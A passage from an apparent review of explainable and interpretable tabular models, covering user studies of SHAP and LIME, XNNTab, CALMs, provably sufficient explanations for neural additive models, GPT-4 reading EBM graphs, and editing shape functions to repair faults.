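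*A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2025) describes a study of SHAP explanations with 112 clinicians and developers. The developers cared about interpretability, while the clinicians wanted explanations that made clinical sense. In a study of sepsis predictions, doctors ranked the important features before they saw LIME's explanations. They agreed with the model in 87% of cases, and LIME matched at least two of their features in 69%. This agreement shows the explanations were plausible, but a plausible explanation can make a wrong prediction more convincing.

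*A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) reviews an experiment with more than 1,500 participants. Those who saw explanations were more likely to accept a model's recommendations, including incorrect ones, and their final decisions were no more accurate. The review also cites a survey that found inconsistent results across user studies, so this outcome may not hold for every task.

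Readers can also draw wrong conclusions by filling in what an explanation leaves out. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023) therefore tests readers separately on the information an explanation gives and the information it leaves unspecified. *Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots* (2024) had participants read values from shape functions and work out the effects of changes, then rate their mental effort from 1 to 9. Such ratings can help a designer choose a clearer plot, though a plot that takes little effort to read can still mislead.

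*Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025) considers choosing among equally accurate additive models to suit the individual reader. This is reasonable if the models' graphs differ only in how jagged they look. But if a feature matters in one model and not in another, the reader's preference isn't evidence for either model.

### How much a reader must inspect

*XNNTAB* (Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2025) describes its method, XNNTab, as fully interpretable. XNNTab uses rules instead of curves. It first trains an ordinary network. A second network, a sparse autoencoder, then re-expresses the last hidden layer as a list of learned features. Each feature is meant to have one meaning, and most are meant to be inactive for any given row. The prediction depends on a weighted sum of these features. To interpret a feature, the method searches for a short rule that describes the training rows that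 activate it most strongly, such as "capital gain above 34,569".

The table compares how much material different models contain. The first three rows assume 20 features, and the last uses the published averages for Credit-g, a dataset of 1,000 credit applicants.

| Model | Whole model | One prediction |
|---|---|---|
| NAM | 20 curves | 20 values |
| EBM with the default number of pairs | 20 curves and 18 heatmaps | 38 values |
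| TabNet with five steps | Five masks for every row | Five masks with up to 100 weights |
| XNNTab on Credit-g | 57 learned features | 19 rules with about 55 conditions |

For 10,000 rows, TabNet produces 50,000 masks, so people have to rely on averages.

The number of active features a person has to interpret in an XNNTab prediction varies widely, from an average of 3.3 on the Spambase email data to 115 on CoverType. On Credit-g, XNNTab's 19 rules bring no gain in accuracy over logistic regression, with a macro F1 (the F1 score averaged over the classes) of 0.700 against 0.701 for logistic regression.

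The rules are also only approximate labels. On Spambase, each rule covers between 31% and 56% of the rows that strongly activate its feature. The network adds up activations rather than rules, so a reader can't reproduce a prediction from the rules as they could from a NAM's curves. Elhadri and colleagues acknowledge that the rules are post-hoc and sometimes missing, and that many active features make the model harder to interpret.

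Conditionally additive local models (CALMs) use fewer heatmaps than GA2Ms. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) gives the example of hourly bicycle rentals, where a GA2M represents the effect of the hour with one curve and seven heatmaps. A CALM can instead use one curve for working days and another for days off. Using these two curves removed 83% of the difference in error between the additive model and the GA2M.

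In a study by CALM's designers, 25 participants answered questions more accurately from its plots than from GA2M heatmaps. The study was small, but it tested comprehension and supports Koike's complaint that heatmaps are hard to use. But in a CALM, the hour also determines which temperature curve applies, so changing the hour can make the prediction jump in a way that the hour's own curves don't show. A dotted line on the plots marks these points.

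Curves, masks, rules and SHAP values all describe a prediction in terms of the table's columns, so they help only readers who know what the columns mean. For example, one of XNNTab's spam rules includes the condition "char_freq_24 > 0.0595". Few readers would guess that 24 is the hexadecimal code for a dollar sign and that the condition tests how often that sign appears.

In *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations*, Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026) tried to solve this problem before training. They asked people how well they understood each feature in a telephone-customer dataset and a medical one. For each dataset, they trained one random forest on the five most informative features and another on the five most understandable features from a larger group of informative ones. They then turned SHAP values into written explanations.

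In direct comparisons, participants preferred the explanations with understandable features more often than chance. When they rated explanations individually, the difference wasn't significant. The loss of accuracy was small, so the method seems worth trying, but the preference doesn't show that participants understood the model better.

### Explanations with a guarantee

A sufficient explanation is a set of features whose values guarantee the predicted class, whatever values the other features take. Researchers often let the other features vary only within a stated distance of their actual values, so the guarantee holds only within that range.

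Suppose an additive model approves loans with a score of at least 0, and an applicant scores 2.0. Within the allowed range, changing each feature could lower the score by at most this much:

| Feature | Largest possible fall |
|---|---|
| Income | 1.6 |
| Debts | 1.1 |
| Age | 0.5 |
| Length of credit history | 0.3 |

If debts, age and credit history all take their worst values, the score falls by 1.9 and the applicant still gets the loan. Income alone is therefore a sufficient explanation, and no smaller one exists. But a search that starts by letting income and credit history vary, which can also lower the score by 1.9, can't let debts or age vary as well without risking a refusal. It ends with debts and age as the explanation. Neither can be dropped, though the pair is twice as large as the smallest explanation. Both explanations are correct, and an applicant given only one wouldn't know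 about the other.

In an ordinary network, the largest fall in the output from changing age may depend on income, so the falls for separate features don't add up. Finding the smallest sufficient set can mean checking every subset of the features, and 20 features have over a million subsets. Each check is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. In an additive model, one can calculate the largest fall for each curve separately, sort the features by it, and release those with the smallest falls first.

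Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026) turn this into an algorithm for NAMs in *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*. It uses a verifier, a program that can prove a statement about a network's output for every input in a region. For each curve, the verifier checks whether the output always stays above a given value. Each check halves the range that could contain the minimum, and this search stops when the range is narrow enough to sort the features. A second search by halving finds how many features the algorithm can release. With 20 features, this takes about five checks of the whole model.

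The researchers compared their algorithm with the standard search, which releases features one at a time and guarantees only that no feature in the result is unnecessary. The table shows the average explanation size and the time per explanation.

| Method | Breast cancer | Credit | FICO HELOC |
|---|---|---|---|
| New algorithm | 4.0 features, 36 s | 3.8 features, 133 s | 5.6 features, 318 s |
| Standard search, fixed order | 16.6 features, 635 s | 12.4 features, 474 s | 15.6 features, 146 s |
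| Standard search, ordered by sensitivity | 16.3 features, 637 s | 3.8 features, 408 s | 9.5 features, 250 s |

Bassan and colleagues say their method substantially reduces computation time. It did on the first two datasets, but on FICO HELOC it was slower than both alternatives and took over five minutes per explanation. Its explanations on that dataset were much shorter, which may justify the extra time for a disputed loan but not for every loan application.

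They also replaced each verifier call with 1,000 evenly spaced samples. This took five to seven seconds, but the verifier could confirm only 31% of the resulting explanations on the credit data and 25% on FICO HELOC. Samples can miss a narrow dip in a curve, so a person looking at a graph drawn from them can miss it too. The experiments measured speed, size and sufficiency, and didn't test whether applicants or loan officers found the explanations useful.

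### Where additive models stay hard to explain

*Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025), an earlier paper involving two of the same researchers, proves the results below on how the difficulty depends on the question and the type of curve. "Fast" means that there is a method whose running time grows only polynomially with the size of the model, and "hard" means that no such method exists under standard assumptions in complexity theory.

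| Question | Few possible values per feature, any curves | Continuous features, splines | Continuous features, NAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest sufficient set | Fast | Fast | Hard |
| Fewest features to change for a different class | Fast | Fast | Hard |
| SHAP values of a numerical prediction | Fast | Fast | Hard |
| SHAP values of a predicted class | Hard | Hard | Hard |
| Whether a feature can ever change the class | Hard | Fast | Hard |

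When a feature has only a few possible values, a program can find the lowest point of any curve by trying them all. A spline's lowest point can be calculated from its formula. A neural network's curve can have so many bends that finding its lowest point is hard in the worst case. The 2026 algorithm doesn't contradict this result, because it reduces the number of verifier queries, and each query can still be hard. The subnetworks in a typical NAM are small enough for the verifier to handle.

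SHAP values for a predicted class are hard to compute because the model applies a threshold to its score. Whether a change in one feature alters the class depends on how close the other features have brought the score to the threshold, so the features interact even though their contributions to the score are additive. SHAP values on the logit scale avoid this problem because the centred curves already give them.

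The last question can be hard even when each feature has only a few values. A curve may move the score by 0.1, but this changes the class only if some combination of the other features puts the score within 0.1 of the threshold. Finding such a combination may require searching a huge number of them.

The paper also classes EBMs with NAMs as hard for continuous features, but this should matter little in practice, because a program can find the minimum of an EBM's curve by reading its lookup table. Bassan and colleagues recommend dividing features into bins, and they also recommend rounding a model's numbers to make class-level SHAP values easier to compute. This kind of checking is easier with an EBM's steps than with a NAM's smooth curves.

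### Language models as readers of curves

A language model can also read shape functions if a program writes them out as lists of values. In *Data Science with LLMs and Interpretable Models*, Bordt, Lengerich and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 the graphs of EBMs one at a time. The whole pneumonia model took 43,592 tokens, too many for the version they used, but no single graph needed more than 2,345. This approach is possible because the models are additive, so the values of each curve don't depend on the other curves.

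GPT-4 read 64 of 75 values correctly and found the largest jump in 27 of 31 graphs. It recognised 11 of 12 monotone graphs (those that only rise or only fall), but it also called nine of the 50 others monotone. Nearly half of the graphs it called monotone were therefore not, although most of these were nearly monotone. GPT-3.5 read only three of the 75 values correctly. Both models are now old, so these error rates are weak evidence of how well current models would do.

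GPT-4 also identified a drop in the predicted risk of death from pneumonia at high levels of creatinine, a marker of poor kidney function. It generated two possible explanations, that few patients had such high levels or that those patients received more intensive care. A clinician rated the answer as accurate and potentially useful. The graph can't show which explanation is right, and GPT-4 may have reproduced the second from published accounts of the pneumonia data.

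Bordt and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 was reading the graphs or relying on memory by swapping the effects of being male and female in a model of survival on the Titanic. GPT-4 correctly described the reversed effect and called it counterintuitive. They consider this encouraging but far from conclusive, and advise experts to treat such answers as hypotheses to verify.

### Finding and repairing a fault

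The best argument for readable curves is that people have used them to find real faults. Odd shapes led researchers to the normal heart rates coded as zero, the filled-in PF ratios and the misleading effect of asthma. In each case, somebody knew the data or the patients' care well enough to work out what the shape meant. Most of the data scientists in the study by Kaur and colleagues were unfamiliar with their dataset, so their poor results don't show that a team with a domain expert would miss as much.

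After finding a fault, an expert can change the curve directly. *GAM Changer* (2021) presents a tool that displays a shape function and lets the user edit part of it. The tool immediately recalculates the model's performance on a sample of rows. The edit applies to every future prediction and needs no retraining. TabNet has no equivalent, because it computes new masks for each row. Kim and colleagues set the curve for race to zero, which improved their fairness measure but slightly reduced accuracy.

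The performance display can discourage users from making a correct edit, however. Asthma predicts survival among the test patients too, so deleting its effect would tend to lower the measured accuracy, even though the edited model would be safer for deciding whom to admit. Zhong and colleagues' search for near-optimal models lets the other curves adjust to a requested change, but it also accepts only models that fit the existing data well.

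Some problems that appear in a curve are better fixed in the data. Smoothing out the drop at a PF ratio of 332 would treat the few patients who really had that value more sensibly, but the model would lose the information that doctors had seen no need to test the other patients recorded at 332. It would be better to record "not measured" as a separate category and retrain the model.
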